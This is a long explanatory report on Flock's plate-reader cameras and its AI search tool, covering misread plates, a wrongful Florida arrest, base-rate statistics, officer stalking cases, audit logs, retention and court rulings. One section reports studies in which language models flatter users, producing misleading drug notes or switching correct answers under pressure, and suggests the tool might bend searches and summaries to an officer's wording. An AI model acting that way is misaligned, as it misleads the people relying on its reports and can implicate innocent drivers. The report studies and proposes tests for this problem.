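Repeated errors like this matter more for a pattern search than for a hot list. Random misreads would rarely give a car three false sightings in three days, but a camera that makes the same mistake every morning can make a car that was never there appear to have a routine. The number of sightings would then make the result look reliable, even though they all came from one fault.

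Flock advertises that its cameras capture over 98 percent of plates and read over 96 percent correctly. Red Banyan takes the second figure to mean individual characters, so a seven-character plate would be read correctly only about 75 percent of the time (0.96 to the seventh power). This is probably too pessimistic, because if the 96 percent refers to whole plates, the two figures multiply to about 94 percent, close to the 93 in 100 that Flock has claimed elsewhere. Flock could resolve the ambiguity by publishing its method.

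Flock has argued against outside tests. In a dispute over tests by IPVM, it said that controlled testing at a single point in time does not reflect real conditions. This objection has some merit, since weather and mounting matter a lot. But Roseville's review did reflect real conditions, and its results were worse than any figure Flock advertises.

The Los Angeles number measures a different fault. The cameras had read the plates correctly, but the entries for those plates were out of date. The audit doesn't specify how many of the 161 drivers the police pulled over. An officer could discover the mistake by checking the records before stopping anyone.

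Accounts of the audit have become less accurate as they spread. 404 Media wrote that police had improperly "investigated" 161 people, under a headline about innocent people being pulled over. A Futurism story, quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, said every alert ended in a traffic stop. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* then reported that the audit had found a 32.3 percent error rate for Flock's cameras. The audit contains no such rate, and the alerts came from patrol car cameras supplied by Axon, a Flock competitor.

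| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | Roseville police, 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 | Share of alerts caused by a misread plate | Treating it as the share of all plates misread |
| 161 | Los Angeles audit, August and September 2025 | Plates read correctly on cars that weren't stolen | Calling all of them traffic stops, or Flock's errors |
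| 32.3% | Reporters, dividing 161 by the sum of 161 and 337 | False alarms among alerts with one of two outcomes | Calling it the audit's error rate |

The 32.3 percent leaves out most of the alerts. Of the 5,911 different plates that set off an alert, 4,575 had the software's default outcome, "no action taken." The 161 plates found to be out of date are about 2.7 percent of the 5,911. Nobody knows how many of the others were also out of date, so neither percentage is an actual error rate.

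Slashdot quotes Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, blaming bad alerts mostly on the FBI's national database. Old entries are a problem that better cameras can't solve. According to the Los Angeles audit, however, the alerts came from state, city and county lists. The city's police department already partly addresses the problem on its own list by having manual entries expire after three days, but the sheriff's entries don't expire automatically.

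A wrong lead of this kind can be dangerous. An alert doesn't immediately show a Los Angeles officer why the plate is on the list. Of the 68 stops that led to arrests during the audit, officers treated 46 as high-risk, which generally means calling for backup, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. A driver whose recovered car is still on the list could face the same treatment.

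### The arrest of Lindsey Isaacs

The wrong person can go to jail even when the scan is correct and the car is correctly identified. At 9:53 p.m. on October 4, 2025, the driver of a Dodge Durango caused a crash that killed three people on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida, and drove away. A witness at the scene told the Florida Highway Patrol that the Durango was black.

FlaglerLive, a local news site, reports that two minutes earlier, a plate reader three miles west had recorded a black Durango traveling toward the crash site. The Durango belonged to Lindsey Isaacs. Investigators used other plate readers to trace it to her apartment complex in Palm Coast, and a tow truck took it away before dawn.

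Besides the camera evidence, sheriff's deputies suspected Isaacs because they believed that damage on her car matched one of the cars in the crash. She said she hadn't hit anything. But according to FlaglerLive, she also told investigators that she hadn't gone anywhere after 6:30 that evening, while a store's video showed her getting into the car at 8:20. An investigator could reasonably have become more suspicious because of this, although people misremember times and hide things for many reasons.

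Evidence against this theory was available from the first night. A 911 caller had reported a maroon Durango with a plate beginning 458, according to WKMG's *FHP faces questions over arrest of wrong driver in deadly chain-reaction crash* (2026). That didn't match Isaacs's. Another witness had the other car's full plate number, and the arrest report mentioned neither, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*.

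The Highway Patrol kept the car for six months and arrested Isaacs in mid-April 2026 on eight felony counts, including three of vehicular homicide. The charges carried a combined maximum sentence of 145 years, according to FlaglerLive. Isaacs told senators at a September hearing that she spent 13 days in jail, the first three in solitary confinement (Figueroa, 2026, *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*).

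Prosecutors doubted the case and asked for another look. A specialist Highway Patrol team listened to the 911 call, interviewed witnesses nobody had questioned, and found red paint on the other vehicles, WFTV reports. It found no crash damage on Isaacs's car. The team then followed a maroon Durango through the regional camera system to a body shop, where the owner had photographs of the damage. The Durango's computer had recorded a speed of 112 miles per hour seconds before a possible crash.

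On May 22, prosecutors announced that they would not charge Isaacs, and they charged another woman. Hawley's letter places this "seven months later," which is roughly right counting from the crash, but it was about five weeks after the arrest.

Isaacs has since sued, accusing troopers of swearing to scratches that didn't exist and never downloading the data from her car's recorder, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida woman wrongly arrested in deadly I-4 crash sues FHP troopers*. Published accounts don't report a court ruling on those allegations. The Highway Patrol has said it is reviewing the case and can't comment on pending litigation.

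The scan was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Covering three miles in two minutes takes an average of 90 miles per hour, which sounds incriminating because witnesses reported a speeding SUV. But if both times were rounded down to the minute, the real gap could have been nearly three minutes, and a car averaging about 60 miles per hour could have covered the distance. Plenty of other drivers presumably passed the same camera at about the same time. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Isaacs's attorney did his own time-and-distance analysis.

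There is no sign that investigators used OS Investigate, but the case is still the best published example of what such a tool might do well and what can go wrong with it. The most important missed record was a 911 call, and OS Investigate can search dispatch logs. If the right agencies had connected their records, a search for Durangos near the crash might have shown a trooper the maroon one on the first night, though a search for a *black* Durango might just as easily have left it out.

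The Institute for Justice keeps a list of such cases. It reports that in July 2026, police in Richmond, Virginia, had a woman's car towed because an erroneous Flock result placed it near a shooting. Red Banyan counts at least 27 cases on the list and reports that machine error explains only about a third of them, while old data and unchecked alerts explain the rest. These proportions are rough because the list depends on which cases reach the news. Neither the list nor Flock's 3,000 successes can establish a success or failure rate.

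### Why a rare pattern still returns mostly innocent drivers

A tool that is right about nearly every driver it rules out can still be wrong about nearly every driver it names if very few of the people it searches are guilty. Statisticians call the share of guilty people among those searched the base rate, and it is tiny in a search of a whole city.

In a hypothetical example, a city's cameras have recorded 50,000 cars, and burglars used five of them. A pattern search looks for cars that were near the burgled streets on several nights. It finds four of the burglars' cars, but it also matches 1 percent of the other 49,995, or about 500 cars. Of the roughly 504 cars the search returns, fewer than one in a hundred was used by burglars.

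| Evidence so far | Burglars' cars that fit | Innocent cars that fit | Chance that a car on the list is a burglar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 49,995 | 0.01% |
| Pattern search | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Also fits a witness's partial plate | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
| Also fits tire marks at a scene | 2.9 | 0.1 | 97% |

(The fractions are averages over many such investigations. The partial plate fits 90 percent of burglars' cars and 0.5 percent of innocent ones, and the tire marks fit 80 percent and 4 percent.)

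The pattern search was useful because it cut 50,000 cars to about 500. Police can use that list to look for more evidence, but a car's presence on it is a very poor reason to stop anyone. At least half the cars on the list would belong to burglars only if the pattern matched no more than about one innocent car in 12,500. A prompt such as "three or more shops in three days" will match far more innocent cars than that.

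Showing officers only the top few results solves the problem only if the ranking is good at putting guilty drivers first. If it isn't, the drivers of the top three cars on this list are almost certainly all innocent.

The later rows show how quickly independent evidence can improve a lead. The witness's partial plate rules out nearly all the innocent cars because being nearby doesn't make an innocent driver more likely to have a matching plate. The tire marks help for the same reason, and each piece of evidence could have contradicted the lead.

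This fails if two records have the same source. Suppose the witness gave the partial plate to a 911 operator and then repeated it to a detective. The partial plate is now in both the dispatch log and the case file, so a merged search finds two records that agree. An officer who counts them as separate evidence would raise the estimated chance from 59 to 99.6 percent. The correct figure is still 59 percent, or very slightly higher if the witness's repeating the plate makes a slip of the tongue less likely.

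The same mistake is easy to make with search results. Investigators in the Isaacs case looked for a black Durango because a witness had described one, so finding that she drove one showed only that the search had worked. Her car would have been stronger evidence if they had found her some other way and then learned what she drove.

Assessing a lead also requires weighing the evidence against it. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain car caused a serious crash, and then finds no damage on it. If a car that caused the crash would look undamaged 2 percent of the time, and a car that didn't would look undamaged 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A tool that gathers only matching records can't make this correction.

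### Prompts that lead the model

The wording of a request could add to these errors. Chad Marlow contrasted asking the model whether there are criminal patterns with telling it to find some, and said the lack of limits on prompts lets police "lead the AI," according to The Next Web. An ordinary database search doesn't have this weakness, because a query for cars that passed a camera on Tuesday returns the same cars whatever the officer hopes to find.

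The wording of a request could affect OS Investigate's output in at least two ways. The model chooses which functions to call and with what dates and limits, so a demand for suspects might lead it to search a wider area until it finds something. It then writes the summary, where "passed four shops" can become "possibly scouting four shops" without any change in the data. The second effect is probably harder to notice because the underlying records are all correct.

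Researchers have measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user, in other fields. In a 2025 study, *When helpfulness backfires*, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five language models to write notes telling people to switch from one drug to another, although both names referred to the same drug. The models could match the names correctly when asked, but the three from OpenAI wrote the misleading note every time. When the researchers added permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts first, the best models refused in more than nine cases out of ten.

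In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematics and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in about 58 percent of cases. Most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15 percent of all cases a right answer became wrong. A model's agreement under pressure is therefore weak evidence that the user was right.

These results support Marlow's concern but don't prove that it applies to OS Investigate. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may resist false premises much better. The drug study also suggests that instructions to the model can help a great deal, but Flock's are hidden. Errors may be harder for an officer to catch than for a doctor, who can look up whether two drug names mean the same thing, because there is usually no reference book that shows whether a car's route is suspicious.

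Human analysts have the same weakness. Police built a case around Isaacs's black Durango without a language model. But a colleague may ask an eager detective why he picked that car, and may not think to question an AI-written summary because it looks like the result of a neutral search.

An agency could test this cheaply before buying the tool by taking old records from a quiet week, submitting Marlow's two wordings and a neutral one several times each, and counting the vehicles the tool names. If the demand for patterns produces a dozen suspects and the question produces none, the suspects come from the wording rather than the records. The ready-made prompts are worth testing the same way, since officers will probably use them most.

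### Checks before a stop or an arrest

The strongest evidence that checking works comes from Roseville, where requiring someone to verify the plate before acting on an alert kept false ones from leading to stops. This check takes moments and needs no new technology. But it only catches misread plates, so it would not have helped Isaacs or the drivers in Los Angeles.

| Check | Needed before | Error it can catch |
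|---|---|---|
| Compare the photograph with the plate and the car on the road | A stop | A misread plate, as in Roseville |
| Ask the agency that listed the plate whether the entry is still valid | A stop | An old entry, as in Los Angeles |
| Find out which search picked the car, and why | A stop | A vague description or pattern that looks like a firm match |
| Establish who was driving | An arrest | An owner who wasn't in the car |
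| Find evidence that did not come from the search | An arrest | A coincidence, or one source counted twice |
| Look for records that contradict the lead | An arrest | A suspect who fits only part of the evidence |
| Have someone outside the investigation review it | An arrest | A theory that nobody has questioned |

The third check is most necessary with OS Investigate, because a pattern search result may mean only that a car was often in the area. An officer on the roadside needs to know that before deciding how to approach the car.

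Isaacs's first attorney raised the fourth in a motion to throw out the arrest warrant. He argued that the sworn statement behind it relied on her owning the car and never established that she was driving. The specialist team did the next two when it examined the paint and the 911 call, and its involvement was the last. All of this was possible in October 2025, when the car was already in an evidence lot, and nothing about the case required an arrest before somebody had listened to the call.

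If a child is missing, police may have to look for a car on weak evidence, and the urgency may justify the risk of stopping the wrong driver. Because the evidence is still weak, officers have reason to approach the driver calmly and explain the stop. Urgency doesn't justify an arrest on such evidence six months after a crash.

Officers who ask a judge for a warrant should also disclose how the search worked and how many other vehicles matched it. A match is much weaker evidence against a suspect if 40 other vehicles also matched than if the suspect's car was the only one.

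## Permissions, search reasons, logs and deletion

Officers need permission to search OS Investigate and must give a reason. The system should then log the search, and the scans should eventually be deleted. Most of the evidence on how well these controls work comes from Flock's ordinary plate reader searches, which have a long public record of misuse.

### Who can run which search

WIRED reportedly found that 41 of the 69 prewritten prompts need no special permission. The other 28 presumably do, but published accounts don't list them or explain what the permission is.

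The count probably matters less than where the software checks permissions. A permission tied to a prompt's original wording would offer little protection once an officer had edited the request. A safer design checks the officer's permissions on the server each time the model calls a function. An officer with no right to search the commercial identity database would then get nothing from it, however the request was worded.

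Agency leaders decide which officers get a login, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. This does not protect against a leader who misuses the system. Public search logs show that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the license plates of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. State agents arrested him, and he died before trial.

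A login also identifies an officer only if nobody else uses it. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In August 2026 Flock began requiring every user to confirm their identity with something besides a password, which should make it harder to use someone else's login.

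Permissions between agencies can fail too. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had switched on a nationwide setting without telling them, according to a police oversight board's recommendations published by the City of Berkeley (2026). Federal agencies could then search the city's scans. A statewide setting had also been active on 29 of the 30 cameras since installation. Over more than a year, more than 250 California agencies used it to run about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorized. The officers who ran them may well have had valid logins and real cases.

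A similar mistake in OS Investigate could expose case files as well as scans. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, warns in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that when broad sharing is the default, an agency that makes no decision has in effect agreed to it.

### What a stated reason proves

Gizmodo reports that the reason field in OS Investigate apparently has no minimum length or required detail, though Flock's servers may enforce such requirements. Experience with Flock's ordinary searches suggests that it is worth testing whether they do.

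In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times over about two months. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, he entered "investigation" as the reason for each search, and the system accepted it.

One-word reasons are also common in searches that nobody has called improper. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, obtained the local police logs and found that 85 percent of searches had a one-word reason, such as "drugs" or "suspicious." Officers had linked fewer than 3 percent of searches to a criminal case. Many of the searches may have been legitimate, but a supervisor couldn't tell which from the log.

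Flock has tried to improve the search reason field. In June 2025 it introduced a filter to block impermissible searches, but officers discovered that it would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe," according to the ACLU (2026). The company later replaced the text box with a menu. In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell told agencies that choosing an offense type had been mandatory since December 2025. The menu makes logs easier to sort, but an officer can still choose "burglary" when that isn't the real reason for the search.

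A more detailed reason can also be false. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer accused of tracking his then-girlfriend had labeled the searches "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. He has pleaded not guilty. That label is more specific than "investigation," but only a comparison with other police records would show whether a welfare check had taken place.

Honestly entered search reasons have also shown that police use the cameras for much smaller matters than the serious crimes mentioned when a city buys them. EFF analyzed millions of searches and found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of the department's searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks nationwide. The school system defended them as a way to deal with residency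 fraud.

Officers at 26 agencies gave noise complaints as a reason, and others wrote "employment." The loitering searches that Corvin reported also came to light through the labels police had used. In all these cases the reason field recorded the stated reason but didn't stop the search. A written policy should settle whether police should use a national camera network to check school enrollment, and software can enforce that policy only after somebody has decided it.

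A logged reason can also make a search look worse than it was. The police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, told EFF that "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words by an investigator who had come across a possible violation of a protective order. So a strange log entry justifies asking for the case file, but it doesn't prove misuse.

### What the log must hold when one request runs several searches

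Langley promised police chiefs that a person could retrace the tool's steps, and Police1 quotes him calling this "breadcrumb transparency." The promise is hard to assess because nobody outside the company and its test agencies seems to have examined a record of those steps.

The log of a plate search can be a single line, and Atstupenas recommends that it record who searched for what, when and why. In OS Investigate, one question can lead to several searches, so the record of what was searched becomes much longer. If an officer asks who was near a pharmacy during a break-in, the model might look up the 911 call, search plate scans around that time, check the owners for arrests and fetch their addresses. A log with only the officer's question would leave out all four searches, including the one that attached names to cars.

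| What the log should hold | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The officer's account and the time | Who made the request |
| The request as submitted, including edits to a prewritten prompt | Whether the wording pushed the model toward naming suspects |
| The stated reason and case number | Whether a real case lay behind it |
| Every function call in order, with its inputs | Which databases the model searched, and for whom |
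| The records each call returned, including those the model left out | Whether other people fitted equally well |
| The versions of the model and its hidden instructions | Which rules the model was working under |
| The final answer and anything the officer exported | What the officer saw, and where copies went |

Repeating the request later is a poor substitute for storing the results, because a language model may choose different steps, an agency may have corrected a record, and the scans may be gone. But a log that keeps every result becomes another record of people's movements, so an agency has to limit who can read it and choose a retention period for it as well as for the scans.

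Logging the results also affects whether people can find out that police have searched for them. A private citizen, not the police, discovered the Milwaukee searches when he looked up his own plate in the logs that Have I Been Flocked collects. He could find them because the officer had entered the plate. A pattern search can return a woman's car even if her plate isn't in the request, so a log of requests alone wouldn't show that she was in the results.

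Flock's ordinary search system already has an event log, separate from its search log, that records system changes such as a new user, hot list entry or sharing connection, according to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. Other settings, including retention periods, aren't in a file an agency can download. An auditor who requests only the search log would probably miss a change like Mountain View's.

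Somebody also has to read the logs. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice (2026) says the institute's lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, showed that the people responsible for audits there were understaffed. In Orange City, Florida, an officer ran his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times and her parents' plates at least 39 times in total. A colleague sitting nearby saw her car on his screen and warned him to stop, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*.

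Atstupenas suggests comparing stated reasons with case records, auditing at random times, and checking for searches for plates connected to an officer's partner or family. He thinks officers behave differently when they know that somebody reads the logs. This seems right, though the people who read the logs need oversight too. In Milwaukee, a detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges of misusing it himself.

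### Why deleted scans can survive

The retention period is how long the system keeps a scan before deleting it. Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, deletes Flock scans after 30 days unless police have preserved them for a specific criminal investigation, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. State law allows up to 90 days.

Deletion removes the original scan but usually not what officers have copied from it. A detective can save a photograph as evidence or paste a list of sightings into a report. These copies then follow the rules for case files, which departments often keep for years. Flock Safety recommends storing evidence so that nobody can overwrite the original file. That is sensible for a trial, where both sides need to know that nobody has altered the evidence, but it also makes it harder to remove something included by mistake.

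An AI summary is another kind of copy, and it can outlast the scans it describes. Suppose the tool writes that a car was outside a certain house on four evenings, and an officer adds the sentence to a case file. The scans are then deleted on schedule. Because OS Investigate can search case files, another officer could find the sentence a year later and have no photograph to check it against. A department could avoid much of this problem by saving the scans with any summary it keeps and deleting both when a lead comes to nothing.

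### The changes Flock announced in August 2026

On August 13, 2026, nine days after the Washington Post investigation appeared, Flock announced new safeguards, which Langley (2026) describes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. The ACLU responded to them point by point the same day.

| Flock's change | The ACLU's reply |
|---|---|
| Default retention falls from 30 days to seven | Possibly a step in the right direction, but 48 hours would be better |
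| Evidence Mode lets detectives preserve specific scans for longer | It could end up keeping everything that a search touches |
| Agencies choose the offenses for which others may search their cameras | Officers easily got around earlier blocks of this kind |
| Audit Assistance, which flags abnormal searches, becomes compulsory by the end of 2026, with automatic lockouts | Nobody independent has tested how much misuse it catches |
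| Every police search needs a case code by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, which the system flags for review | Officers got around the earlier requirement to give a reason |

Shorter retention could be the most valuable change. If every customer moved from 30 days to seven, the network would hold about 77 percent fewer scans at any moment. But the seven-day default applies only to new law enforcement customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). The roughly 7,000 agencies that are already customers keep their current periods, so the immediate effect is probably small. Businesses that share cameras with police also keep their own terms. Some cities may switch to save money, since Flock has sometimes charged for longer retention, according to EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), and offers Evidence Mode free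 to agencies that adopt seven days.

The ACLU's worry about Evidence Mode depends on which of two descriptions is accurate. Langley's post describes detectives choosing specific data to preserve, but the ACLU quotes a Flock statement that data is preserved "when a search is tied to a case number." Flock will soon require a case code for nearly every search. If the second description is accurate, almost any search could cause the scans it returns to be kept longer, and a pattern search can return scans of hundreds of innocent drivers. Flock should be able to settle this with a sentence in the contract.

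Case codes are a more promising control than the ACLU suggests. An officer can type any reason, but a case code should correspond to a real file that a supervisor can open. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that the code must come from the agency's records management system. They don't say whether Flock's software confirms that the case exists or that the plate is related to it. If it checks neither, the ACLU's comparison of case codes to the old reason field is fair.

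Savannah's police department fired six employees, four of them officers, and said Audit Assistance had alerted it to the misuse. Hawley's letter contrasts the Milwaukee case with Flock's audit systems, which didn't catch the officer. That is a little unfair as a criticism of Audit Assistance, because the officer had resigned in March 2026 and Flock didn't make the tool generally available until April.

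Audit Assistance looks for searches outside an agency's typical usage, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). It can identify an officer whose searches are unusual for the agency, but it may well miss a bad habit that everyone shares. In Buford, school residency checks were the typical usage. The tool may also miss an officer who makes only a few improper searches. The Menasha officer is accused of only five unauthorized searches, The Marshall Project (2026) reports, and investigators learned of them because his ex-girlfriend complained.

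About a quarter of agencies had turned the tool on by early August, and Langley said on August 13 that more than a third had. In his post, updated on November 11, he still lists mandatory auditing and case codes as changes due by the end of the year. Less than four weeks of the year remain, and Flock doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

### Whether the changes cover OS Investigate

Langley's announcement promises case codes for "all law enforcement searches", which is broad enough to include OS Investigate, but it doesn't mention the tool. Flock calls OS Investigate a separate product, and descriptions of Audit Assistance refer to plate reader searches. The Next Web reports critics' concern that oversight built for manual lookups may not capture leads that software generates.

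Seven-day retention would limit how far back the tool can search an agency's own scans, but it wouldn't limit searches of arrest records, case files or a data broker's files. Existing customers keep their current retention periods, so most agencies could presumably still run the prewritten witness search over its full 14 days.

Case codes don't suit some prompts. An officer looking for witnesses to a burglary has a case number, but an officer running the prompt for repeat arrests may not, since that prompt doesn't start from a crime. If Flock enforces the rule strictly, the prompt shouldn't run without a case. If officers can enter the number of any open case, the log will link the search to a case unrelated to it. An agency testing the tool could ask Flock which of these happens.

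The lockout, which suspends users whose activity looks abnormal, also needs rethinking, because one OS Investigate request may involve a dozen function calls. If the system counts every call, a diligent detective's activity could look like a stalker's. Counting only requests would make a request that returns the owners of 20 cars look like a single search.

### What the known cases say about how common misuse is

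The Washington Post found at least 50 law enforcement officers accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the targets were the officers' partners, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. Some of the accused have been convicted, and other cases are still open.

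David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the number "infinitesimally small." Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases is about one in 3,000. But the 46 include only misuse that somebody discovered and made public. The ACLU points out that nobody knows whether the audit tools catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. Those rates would put the total at about 48 or 920 violators. The cases also cover several years, during which the number of users changed.

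The way cases come to light suggests that many stay hidden. The Institute for Justice lists dozens of romantic stalking cases and reports that most emerged after victims complained, while internal investigations first uncovered only a few. Reporters found several more after noticing odd patterns in public logs. Many victims would not have complained because they had no reason to suspect a camera network.

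The institute's list has 27 such cases dated August or September 2026, compared with four from the same months of 2025. The increase doesn't show that misuse rose nearly sevenfold, because more agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by then and the Post's investigation had given reporters and police chiefs a reason to look. Flock can reasonably count some of the increase as evidence that its logs work. It argues that the right test is whether a system makes abuse easier to hide or easier to detect. Misuse of a logged system is easier to detect than an officer following someone in a patrol car, but that officer couldn't check thousands of cameras in a few seconds.

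The number of officers is also a poor measure of harm. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for allegedly running more than 6,000 illegal searches of his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew.

An agency could estimate its own rate of improper searches by checking a random sample of searches from its log against the case files. If 1 percent of searches were improper, a sample of 300 would contain none of them only about 5 percent of the time, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. It would be much weaker evidence that no officer is misusing the system, because if a log of 10,000 searches contained five improper ones, a sample of 300 would miss all five about 86 percent of the time.

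## What US law and public bodies say about merged searches

Police may lawfully hold an arrest record, a 911 log and a photograph of a car on a public road. Whether they need a judge's permission to combine them depends on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches. Legally, a search happens when officials intrude on something people reasonably expect to keep private, so a database query may or may not count as a search. If it does, officers looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only on probable cause. The court cases below mostly concern tracking devices, phone records and ordinary plate reader queries, and they apply to OS Investigate only by analogy.

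### Can lawful records add up to a search?

The traditional rule favors the police. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a container of chloroform using a radio beeper hidden inside it. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, because anyone could have watched him. But the Court left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" might be treated differently.

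In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the government had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Five of the nine justices thought such long monitoring invades privacy, even though anyone could have seen each trip. Under this reasoning, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, a month of drives can reveal an illness that one drive to a clinic might not.

The Court went further in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements." The tower records were imprecise, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that police could deduce a detailed log of the man's movements from them "in combination with other information." That passage helps anyone challenging a merged search, because the Court counted what police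 could work out from the records as part of the intrusion.

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* correctly stresses that the Court called this ruling narrow and did not question conventional cameras. But it's debatable whether a national network of searchable cameras is conventional.

Each of these cases involved only one kind of record. The Supreme Court came closer to addressing merged records in a 1989 freedom of information case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. It held that releasing a person's compiled criminal history could invade their privacy even if every entry was already public in some courthouse. The decision weakens the argument that a collection of public facts can't be more private than the facts themselves, though it doesn't decide what counts as a Fourth Amendment search.

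In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court held that looking through lawfully collected data can be a search in its own right. The case concerned emails that the government had gathered through foreign intelligence surveillance. Emails have much stronger protection than arrest records, so the ruling only modestly supports the idea that a merged police search needs a warrant.

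### The Norfolk and San Jose lawsuits

Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over its 176 Flock cameras. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. In January 2026, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026).

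The judge accepted that a plate reader network could become intrusive enough to violate the Constitution. He asked whether Norfolk's had reached that point and answered "not today." The cameras recorded each resident's full plate only two or three times a day on average. When they photographed a car several times in one day, about 45 to 50 minutes usually passed between sightings. Massachusetts's highest court reasoned similarly in 2020, finding that cameras on two bridges were too few to count as a search but that enough cameras in enough places could.

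Norfolk's win settles little about OS Investigate. In a footnote, the judge limited his description to the technology used in Norfolk and called any extra features Flock offers other customers irrelevant to the case. He also found that the residents could sue over police photographing their cars and storing the images, even though police had never looked them up outside the lawsuit. That could help other drivers sue, since they will rarely know whether they have appeared in someone's search results.

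The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four neighboring states, and *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) set out their case in April. The appeal seems to be undecided. A supporting brief from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, is more relevant to merging. EPIC (2026) argues that police combine plate data with other data to infer people's identities.

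The same appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it ruled against a Baltimore program in which aircraft photographed most of the city by day. People appeared only as dots, and the city argued that the dots did not identify anyone. The majority took into account that police could work out who a dot was from other sources, such as cameras on the ground. A license plate is much easier to connect to a name than a dot, although the aircraft recorded movement far more continuously than roadside cameras do.

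The EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose in November 2025 over warrantless searches of license plate data. San Jose police and other California agencies had searched the city's database 3,965,519 times between June 5, 2024, and June 17, 2025, or about 10,500 times a day. Many of these searches probably covered numerous cities at once, so the total doesn't mean that officers were especially interested in San Jose. But with this many searches, a warrant requirement would be a large change from current practice.

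The San Jose suit relies on California's constitution, which expressly lists privacy as a right. A California court could therefore require warrants even if the Norfolk residents lose their appeal.

### What *Chatrie* decided about searches without a suspect

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on a search that began with a place and time instead of a suspect. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied locations without names. Officers narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

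In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a Fourth Amendment search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected the government's argument that about two hours of data was too little to count, reasoning that even short monitoring can reveal a lot and that the protection doesn't depend on the quantity of information. The Court also held that the data did not lose protection because Chatrie had shared it with Google.

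The way police found Chatrie closely resembles a pattern search. The ruling on short periods also weakens the defense that a handful of plate scans is too few to matter. The majority was troubled that police could reconstruct anybody's past movements with little effort, and stored scans are meant to let them do that.

Other parts of the reasoning apply poorly to plate readers. Google's service recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, including inside homes and doctors' offices, and many people used it as a personal journal. Drivers don't use plate-reader records that way. Plate readers also record only vehicles on the road, so the argument from *Knotts* is stronger for them than for phones.

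The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the appeals court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would already have found a violation, because no judge supervised the narrowing and the process left too much to Google and the police. Her objection could also apply to OS Investigate, since the language model can narrow a list without a judge, or even the officer, choosing each step.

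### How lower courts have split since then

The law professor Orin Kerr expected *Chatrie* to make courts rethink plate readers. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), he wrote that the first ruling he knew of after *Chatrie* favored the police. In that case, *United States v. Riley*, officers investigating two kidnappings had searched two California cities' cameras and received four photographs from each city. The judge found that the officers could not have reconstructed the defendant's complete routes, "even in combination with information from other sources."

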